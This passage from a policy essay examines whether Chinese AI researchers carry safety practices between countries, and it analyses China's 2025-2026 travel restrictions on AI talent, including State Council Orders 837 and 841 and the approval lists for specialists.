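The two state-backed institutes best fit the idea that researchers who move take safety practices with them. Zhou supports one of the largest groups of safety researchers in China and argues that safety and capability should advance at the same rate. Huang signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on the largest models and wants as much investment in countering risks as in development. But the essay on the two men finds no sign of this in how his academy spends its resources. Zhou also spoke little in public about AI safety until some years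 after he had left IBM, so he may have formed his views in China.

Moonshot and DeepSeek are harder to rank. Moonshot's tests of Kimi K2 in 2025 covered several kinds of harmful request and included models by DeepSeek and Alibaba for comparison. They measured how often a model refused to help, not how much harm it could do if someone bypassed the refusals. DeepSeek's reported tests addressed that more serious question by checking for abilities such as self-copying and carrying out cyberattacks, but outsiders can't check them. DeepSeek signed the industry commitments of December 2024 but was missing from the updated version of July 2025, which five new companies joined. Moonshot was not among the three Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments by then.

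Independent ratings also leave open whether researchers who move take safety practices with them. The Future of Life Institute, the American organisation that published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, grades leading AI companies in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. DeepSeek and Z.ai received a D, and Alibaba Cloud, whose chief technology officer had studied at Columbia and worked at Microsoft, received a D minus. The index did not cover Moonshot or Shanghai AI Laboratory. It also relies heavily on what companies publish, so a laboratory that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing will score badly.

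Even a perfect correlation across four laboratories would be weak evidence that leaders bring safety practices back from abroad. If their experience abroad made no difference, the two laboratories led by returnees would still have a one-in-six chance of being the two most careful. The laboratories also differ in funding. Shanghai AI Laboratory receives state support and does not depend on selling a chatbot, so it risks less by publishing unflattering test results than a company that needs customers. Separating the effect of leadership from that of funding would require dozens of laboratories, or a few that changed leaders while little else changed.

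Staff below the leadership may also bring safety practices with them. DeepSeek employs dozens of people who have worked or studied in the United States, and any of them might have argued for more testing. Outsiders would not know, because companies rarely publish internal disagreements. Time at American universities does not guarantee caution, however. He Jiankui spent years at them before returning to China, where he edited human embryos.

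### Emigrants in Western laboratories

Emigrants can also change the norms of the laboratories they join. Lilian Weng earned her first degree at Peking University and her doctorate at Indiana University, and joined OpenAI in 2018. After GPT-4 was released in 2023, she built up the team responsible for product safety, and she led safety research there until she left in November 2024. She helped develop these practices in California rather than bringing them from China, where they did not yet exist. Hers is a single case, so it does not show how often emigrants come to set safety practices for others.

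Suspicion of Chinese researchers may make it harder for them to influence safety practices at their new workplaces. A safety norm works only if people feel able to criticise colleagues who ignore it, and sometimes to challenge their employer. An engineer on an H-1B visa who loses her job generally has 60 days to find another, change her status or leave the country. She therefore risks more by objecting to a rushed release than an American colleague does. If people doubt her loyalty, she may also hesitate to discuss her concerns with an outside expert, particularly one in China.

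Most of the scientists of Chinese origin surveyed by Xie and colleagues felt unsafe as researchers in the United States, though this evidence does not come from AI companies. Nobody seems to have studied whether such fear keeps AI researchers from raising safety concerns. Public protests are a poor guide because some participants stay anonymous. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter in June 2024 asking for the right to warn the public about AI risks, and six of them withheld their names. A better test would use companies' internal records to compare how often visa holders and citizens in similar jobs report safety problems.

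Hostility can also drive researchers away from a careful laboratory. In 2025 Yao Shunyu, a physicist from China, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind after less than a year. (He is not the Yao Shunyu who left OpenAI for Tencent.) He wrote that Anthropic's public statements about China accounted for about 40 percent of his decision, though he did not think most of his colleagues shared the company's view. His move probably had little effect on safety, because he stayed in the United States and joined another company with a published safety framework.

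### Does admitting these researchers lower the risk from AI?

One argument for welcoming AI researchers from authoritarian states is that it makes dangerous AI less likely. It depends on four claims:

- Their departure slows AI development in the country of origin.
- Laboratories in the host country are more careful.
- The newcomers adopt the host's safety norms.
- The host does not simply use the extra talent to race ahead faster.

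Departures probably slow AI progress in the country of origin, but the effect may be small for China, since its laboratories can recruit at home and seem to be shorter of computing power than of people. The effect also depends on where a researcher would go if the United States turned her away. China would lose her anyway if she went to Britain or Canada, but would keep her if she joined ByteDance.

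Whether researchers who emigrate join a more careful laboratory depends on which company hires them. The three companies with the best grades in the Future of Life Institute's index were all American-owned, but Meta and xAI received the same grade as DeepSeek. A researcher who leaves DeepSeek for Anthropic is probably joining a more careful laboratory, but one who leaves for xAI may not be.

The United States has modestly stronger laws on catastrophic AI risks. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish and follow a plan for managing them. New York passed a similar law in December 2025. The federal government has been less consistent. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI in January 2025, and Vice President Vance said the next month that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Neither country's laws guarantee that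 a laboratory will hold back a dangerous model.

There is no direct evidence that newcomers adopt the host's norms, but admitting them could reduce risk at first even if they don't, as long as their employers enforce safety rules. If a company requires a test before every release, an engineer who thinks the test is pointless still has to run it. Her opinion matters when the rules are unclear, when the team is under deadline pressure to cut the test short, or when she becomes the manager who decides what to test.

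The claim about racing is the weakest. A researcher who moves to a laboratory with more computing power may well speed up AI development there by more than her departure slows it at home. Suppose she would have contributed two units of progress a year in China and contributes three in the United States. Her move then reduces total risk only if each unit of progress carries less than two thirds as much risk in the United States as in China.

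That threshold changes if someone takes her old job, or if she takes a job that somebody else would have filled.

| What happens to the jobs | Progress lost in China | Progress gained in the US | Risk falls if a US unit carries less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody replaces her, and her American job is new | 2 | 3 | 67% of the risk of a Chinese unit |
| A recruit in China contributes 1 | 1 | 3 | 33% |
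| In the US she displaces someone who would have contributed 2 | 2 | 1 | 200% |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The case for admitting a researcher is strongest when she displaces someone in the host country who does not then speed up AI development elsewhere. It is weakest when China can easily replace her and an American company creates a new job for her. Large AI companies can create jobs fairly easily, and China has many graduates, so the 33 percent threshold may often apply. Nobody can yet measure risk per unit of progress well enough to tell whether the United States meets that threshold.

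These figures also leave out how governments and companies react to each other. A larger American lead might give companies time to test more thoroughly. But these companies also compete with each other, and one start-up founder told Field and colleagues that "holding a model back is expensive." If China's leaders thought they were falling behind, they might spend more on AI or impose fewer requirements on their own laboratories. The Franck Report similarly warned in 1945 that a country's attempt to exploit its lead in developing the atomic bomb could start an arms race.

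The argument is much stronger for researchers who work on safety in the host country. If the researcher in the example joined a safety team instead, China would lose her two units of progress and the United States would gain few or none. Laboratories in both countries could also use any methods she published, as Shanghai AI Laboratory did with the British testing software.

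## 2025 to 2026: China's travel controls on AI researchers

China made it harder for some of its AI researchers to travel abroad while the United States was tightening entry for Chinese researchers. In early 2025, Chinese officials advised leading AI researchers not to visit the United States. By September 2026, some of them needed permission for any foreign travel, as did some of their spouses and children. The government has published some of these controls as law, but outsiders know about the rest only from what anonymous sources told reporters.

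### Advice, a blocked sale and approval lists

The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 February 2025 that China had advised its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. According to Timsina's (2025) summary for Reuters, *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*, officials feared that AI experts would reveal confidential information about China's progress, and that the United States would have them detained as bargaining chips. The second fear had a precedent in Canada's 2018 arrest of Huawei's finance chief at America's request. Executives who travelled anyway had to report their plans beforehand, and afterwards tell the authorities what they had done and whom they had met. The advice was not yet a ban. GZERO Media (2025) describes warnings from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, the province where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based.

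Manus, a start-up that makes an AI agent, moved from China to Singapore, but the move did not protect two of its co-founders from travel controls once they were back in China. After Meta bought the company for about $2 billion, Chinese officials investigated the sale and barred the two from leaving the country during the investigation, according to a Financial Times report cited in ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026). heise online's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent* names them as Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao. In April 2026 China ordered Meta to undo the purchase. By late September Meta had begun to separate the two companies' operations and data, according to Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

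On 26 May 2026, Bloomberg reported that some AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed official approval before any trip abroad. ThePrint, which carried the report, says those affected include founders, researchers and executives. Some engineers previously had to report their trips but did not always need to wait for permission. State-owned companies have long held their senior executives' passports, but extending such limits to private firms was unusual. Officials also select people by their importance to the country, not only by rank or employer, so a fairly junior engineer who can rescue a failing training run could need approval when her manager does not.

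The evidence for these lists is thinner than the number of news stories suggests, because nearly all the stories repeat Bloomberg's report. Reuters' *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026) says the agency could not immediately verify that report. China's industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer Bloomberg's questions. But Bloomberg had several sources, and the Wall Street Journal had independently described a milder version a year earlier. The lists very probably exist, though nobody outside the government knows how many names are on them.

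### Order 837 and staff sent abroad

On 1 June the State Council, China's cabinet, published Order 837, rules on outbound investment that took effect on 1 July. Alexander Yen, a doctoral student at Oxford, points out in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* that the order also covers people. For technologies that China bars companies from exporting, it restricts "dispatching technical personnel across borders", organising staff to work abroad, and giving cross-border technical guidance or training.

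Order 837 treats what engineers know as part of an export. A company that may not sell a training method to a foreign partner therefore also may not send engineers to the partner's office to teach it, even if no document leaves China.

The order also sets up a national security review of overseas investments. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026) compares it to "reverse CFIUS", the system the United States uses to screen its own investors' deals in sensitive foreign technology. As of August, the government had not yet specified which investments need review or how companies should file them. Founders who wanted to move a start-up to Singapore, as Manus's founders did, could not tell from the published rules whether they needed permission.

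These provisions mainly concern what companies do with their money and staff. The September exit rules are more likely to affect an engineer who resigns and finds a foreign job on her own.

### Order 841 and its three grounds for an exit ban

CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026) dates State Council Order 841 to 22 July. The order became public on 31 July and took effect on 15 September. Article 4 gives three grounds for barring Chinese citizens from leaving the country. The table is based on the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026).

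| Ground | Who decides | Length of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
| Unlawful acts abroad that endanger national security and interests | A State Council department, or the government of the person's home province once an embassy or similar body has verified the facts | Six months to three years after the person returns to China |
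| Breaking rules on export control, technology trade or similar matters in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry and other State Council departments | None stated |

The technology ground matters most for AI researchers. It requires both a breach of the rules and a possible danger, but not actual damage or a court conviction. Zhou (2026), in *China's new exit and entry regulation*, notes that bans on this ground have no fixed time limit. A ban could therefore last less than six months, or until the ministry decides to lift it.

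Because the article requires a breach, Song and Guan (2026), two lawyers at Han Kun, conclude that the authorities may not stop people merely because of their occupation or employer. That is the natural reading, but how much it protects an engineer depends on how easily officials can find a breach. Song and Guan warn companies that cloud storage, remote access and even conversation might transfer controlled technology abroad. An engineer who explained a restricted method to a foreign colleague on a video call, for example, might have broken the rules. They advise companies to take particular care with staff in AI and with anyone who plans to join a foreign competitor.

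The lawyers' reading limits only the new ground for exit bans under Order 841. Song and Guan point out that Article 12(5) of the older Exit and Entry Administration Law already provides a basis for such bans. It lets State Council departments stop people who may endanger national security and interests from leaving, whether or not they have broken a rule on technology. Officials also kept the Manus founders in China months before Order 841 existed, so they evidently did not need the order to impose an exit ban.

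Article 6 entitles a banned person to written notice of the facts, the reasons, the legal basis and the ways to challenge the decision. Song and Guan take this to mean notice before the ban begins, but the article sets no deadline. Officials may also withhold notice if it could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Since the technology ground is itself about security, they could often invoke this exception, and an engineer might first learn of her ban at the airport. Border officers tell her only what the department that made the decision has asked them to pass on. No ban on an AI researcher under the new ground seems to have become public, but this is weak evidence that there are none, because banned researchers may not have been told.

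The ground on conduct abroad matters to anyone thinking of going home. A brief by Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) points out that embassies and provincial governments make the judgement, based on what a person did in another country. A researcher who had joined a protest in California might wonder whether officials would count it.

### The government's explanation

The government presents the order as routine administration. The state news agency Xinhua says in *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) that the order aims to standardise procedures, protect travellers' rights and safeguard sovereignty, security and development. This English summary mentions refined "restrictive measures" but not the technology ground. Officials said at a press briefing, described by Song and Guan, that the order mainly filled gaps in three areas: the safety of Chinese people abroad,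 the entry of foreigners, and the agencies that arrange travel documents.

Many Chinese people did not find this reassuring. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) quotes a Beijing resident who said he had felt no panic until his social media filled with warnings about 15 September. ABC News reports that a week before that date, the Cyberspace Administration, which polices online discussion, said the rules targeted people involved in illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary travellers. The consultancy Trivium instead saw the rules as further evidence that China is serious about keeping key technology and know-how at home.

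Both descriptions fit the text. Most of its 19 articles are unrelated to AI, and several deal with real problems, such as criminals luring people abroad to work in scam centres. One sentence in Article 4 created the technology ground. The official account does not cover the approval lists because the government has not acknowledged them.

### Relatives, and what the law leaves out

On 28 September Bloomberg reported that the approval requirement now extended to the spouses and children of certain executives at AI and chip companies, who need permission even for short trips. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the report, cites two sources who said that agencies had already told several specialists about the change. The government reportedly plans to add more names over time. Newtalk stresses that the rule is not a blanket ban and may not apply to the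 families of everyone on the lists.

As in the Eastern Bloc, limits on relatives' travel make a specialist who is allowed to travel less likely to stay abroad. They also prevent a couple from moving in stages, with one parent taking the children abroad before the other resigns.

Order 841 does not seem to account for the family rule or the approval lists for specialists. Song and Guan write that the order does not automatically extend restrictions to relatives who apply for residence or nationality abroad. The technology ground in Article 4 also gives nobody the power to stop a DeepSeek engineer who has broken no rule from taking a week's holiday in Thailand. If she is on an approval list, however, she has to ask for permission, which may be refused.

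It is also unclear what would happen if the engineer travelled without asking. Song and Guan explain that travelling without an employer's permission is generally an internal disciplinary matter for public officials. Border officers stop a traveller only if an authority has formally imposed an exit ban and notified them. If the AI lists work the same way, the engineer could board her flight and lose her job afterwards. She could not board if officials had passed her name to the border police. The state can also withhold a passport, which *Exit regulation in the People's Republic of China* (Song, 2022) distinguishes from stopping a passport holder at the border.

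### Who stays, and who leaves sooner?

Most claims about the effects of these controls are still predictions. The approval lists became public in May 2026, and the resulting changes in people's plans will take years to show up in counts of researchers.

| Possible effect | Observed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Key people stay in China | Two Manus founders could not leave during the investigation | Listed engineers stay who would otherwise have emigrated |
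| People leave earlier | No count yet | Ambitious engineers go abroad before they become important enough to list |
| Returnees stay abroad | No count yet | Researchers avoid a country they might be unable to leave again |
| Fewer meetings on safety | Two founders missed trips, one of them on Beijing's instructions | Staff of leading laboratories stop attending |

The first prediction is the safest, since people stopped by the border police do stay. Listed AI engineers keep their jobs, unlike the Soviet refuseniks, so China can expect to lose less of their work. But ThePrint suggests that the restrictions could make it harder for Chinese AI companies to recruit and retain people. Engineers who want to keep travelling can easily do so by working on something the state considers unimportant.

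Bloomberg also expects engineers with global ambitions to choose earlier in their careers between staying and leaving. Enough early departures could defeat the purpose of the controls. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 young engineers will each work for 30 years and become important enough to list after ten. Without controls, ten of them emigrate once they reach that point, and China loses 200 years of work in total. With controls, those ten have to stay, but China loses 30 years of work for each additional engineer who leaves at the start to avoid being trapped later. If six do so, China loses 180 years, slightly less than without controls, but if seven do, it loses 210.

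If the controls deter engineers abroad from returning, China loses their working years too. For example, if four engineers with a combined 120 working years ahead of them leave early, and five others with 20 years each stay abroad instead of returning, China loses 220 working years.

This calculation counts only working years, but the officials who advised against American trips in 2025 were worried about secrets. A new graduate who emigrates knows little that a foreign laboratory doesn't, while an experienced DeepSeek engineer takes much more tacit knowledge. China could therefore lose more working years because of the controls and still keep its best methods from American companies for longer. The lists suggest that Beijing is putting secrecy first for now.

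The controls leave other routes open. American companies can download and study openly available Chinese models. Information also left China in 2026 without anyone travelling. InternetUA relays a report that the Cyberspace Administration was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot AI on suspicion of forwarding users' requests to Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic counted more than 23 million requests from Moonshot between May and July, and said that the forwarded material included names, email addresses and company information. AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) notes that China and the United States have each accused the other of stealing the capabilities of AI models, a kind of copying that exit bans and approval lists do not prevent.

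The effect on researchers abroad may depend on their citizenship. Article 4 applies to Chinese citizens, including those with American residence permits. It does not cover researchers who have become American citizens, because China does not recognise dual nationality. Researchers considering a return therefore have a reason to wait until they are naturalised, which can take many years. However, other Chinese rules allow exit bans on foreigners involved in criminal or civil cases.

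The share of Chinese-educated researchers working in China rose before the approval lists were introduced, so the rise is not evidence of how returnees will react to them. A reasonable test would compare Chinese graduates in AI with those in a field of little strategic interest, before and after May 2026. If AI graduates began to leave sooner or return less often, while the other group did not change, the controls would be the most likely cause. American visa policy would complicate the comparison, since AI students also face particular suspicion under it.

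### Fewer people at safety meetings

Official caution affected attendance at international meetings before anyone needed formal approval to travel. Timsina reports that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, declined an invitation to the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and that another founder had cancelled a trip to the United States the year before on Beijing's instructions. Liang may have declined for his own reasons. Other senior Chinese experts went to Paris, where they launched the country's AI safety association.

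That contrast suggests that technical exchange is most at risk. Professors and former diplomats will probably keep attending international meetings, because the government benefits from having them speak for China. The researchers who train the largest models are the most likely to need approval to travel, and they are the ones who could tell a foreign colleague how a dangerous ability showed up in a test. A meeting without them can still produce a joint statement, but it is less useful for comparing methods.

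Researchers who get permission to travel may talk less freely if they have to report whom they met. A debriefing requirement most inhibits private conversations, which Szilard found the most useful part of Pugwash.

Foreign researchers can travel to China instead, as they did for the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing, and governments can talk directly. According to a Newtalk headline of 27 September, a meeting between President Trump and President Xi ended with an agreement to start a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. Officials may therefore be talking more about AI while engineers are finding it harder to meet. There seems to be no public count of attendance at safety meetings, so it is unknown whether attendance has fallen since May 2026.

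### What host countries can do

Foreign governments cannot recruit people whom China bars from leaving, so their policies mainly affect researchers already abroad and Chinese students and engineers who are not yet on a travel-restriction list. The United States has done little to attract either group. Its visa restrictions and proposed fees deter young engineers whom China's controls might push to leave early.

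Other host countries have offered money to attract researchers. The European Union announced €500 million over three years in May 2025, Britain followed with a £54 million fund that June, and Canada later promised up to C$1.7 billion. They created these programmes mostly in response to cuts in American research funding rather than to China's actions, but Chinese researchers can also benefit. Russia had also used financial benefits to keep its programmers at home.

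Democracies also restrict the spread of technology, but usually by limiting what people may learn or do. Hamamoto's column *China Will Restrict Exit for Technology Cases from September 15* (2026, updated 6 November) compares Order 841 with American and Japanese rules. Under the American "deemed export" rule, a company that shows controlled technology to a foreign employee in California may need a licence, as if it had shipped the technology to her country. Japan has a similar rule for residents under the strong influence of a foreign government. Since 2022 the United States has also required its citizens to get a licence before helping to make certain advanced chips in China, though they may still move there without one.

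Yen thinks Australia and its partners should compete for AI researchers without copying China's controls. He argues that their science became strong because talented people could come, work and leave. He recommends more public research funding, less bureaucracy, and perhaps a special visa for AI specialists within AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States. Most Chinese AI researchers who settled in the United States have stayed without anyone forcing them to, which supports his case for competing without controls.

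He also wants laboratories and universities to consider "flight risk" when they decide whom to hire, train and give access to their most advanced models. For people trained with public money, he would allow cooling-off periods before a new job, duties to report later employment, and repayment clauses. He rejects discrimination by ethnicity or nationality.

It is hard to see how an employer could judge flight risk without relying on the obvious signs that someone might move to China, namely Chinese citizenship, family there and earlier work with Chinese colleagues. Using them would revive the suspicion that surrounded the China Initiative, and that suspicion can push researchers to leave. Yen's own example, Song-Chun Zhu, an AI researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, moved to Beijing in 2020 partly because his identity had drawn suspicion.

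Yao Shunyu had already left OpenAI for Tencent when Yen wrote that no high-profile move from a Western AI company to a Chinese one had become public. Yao's move strengthens Yen's argument that democracies cannot take their researchers for granted, but it does not show that a cooling-off period would have kept Yao at OpenAI. California, where OpenAI is based, does not enforce most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor.

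Repayment clauses have awkward precedents, since the Soviet Union and China both charged graduates for their education before letting them leave. Yen's version is milder because the researcher would agree to it in advance and could leave the country while still in debt. It might not matter at all to someone with an offer from a large AI company, because the new employer could pay. It would be a greater burden for a young academic without such an offer, who probably knows fewer secrets.

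The safeguards could also hinder recruitment. A Chinese engineer who wants to leave before she is put on a travel-restriction list will compare offers from foreign laboratories. If one laboratory restricts her access to its best models because she might return to China, she has less reason to join it or to stay there.
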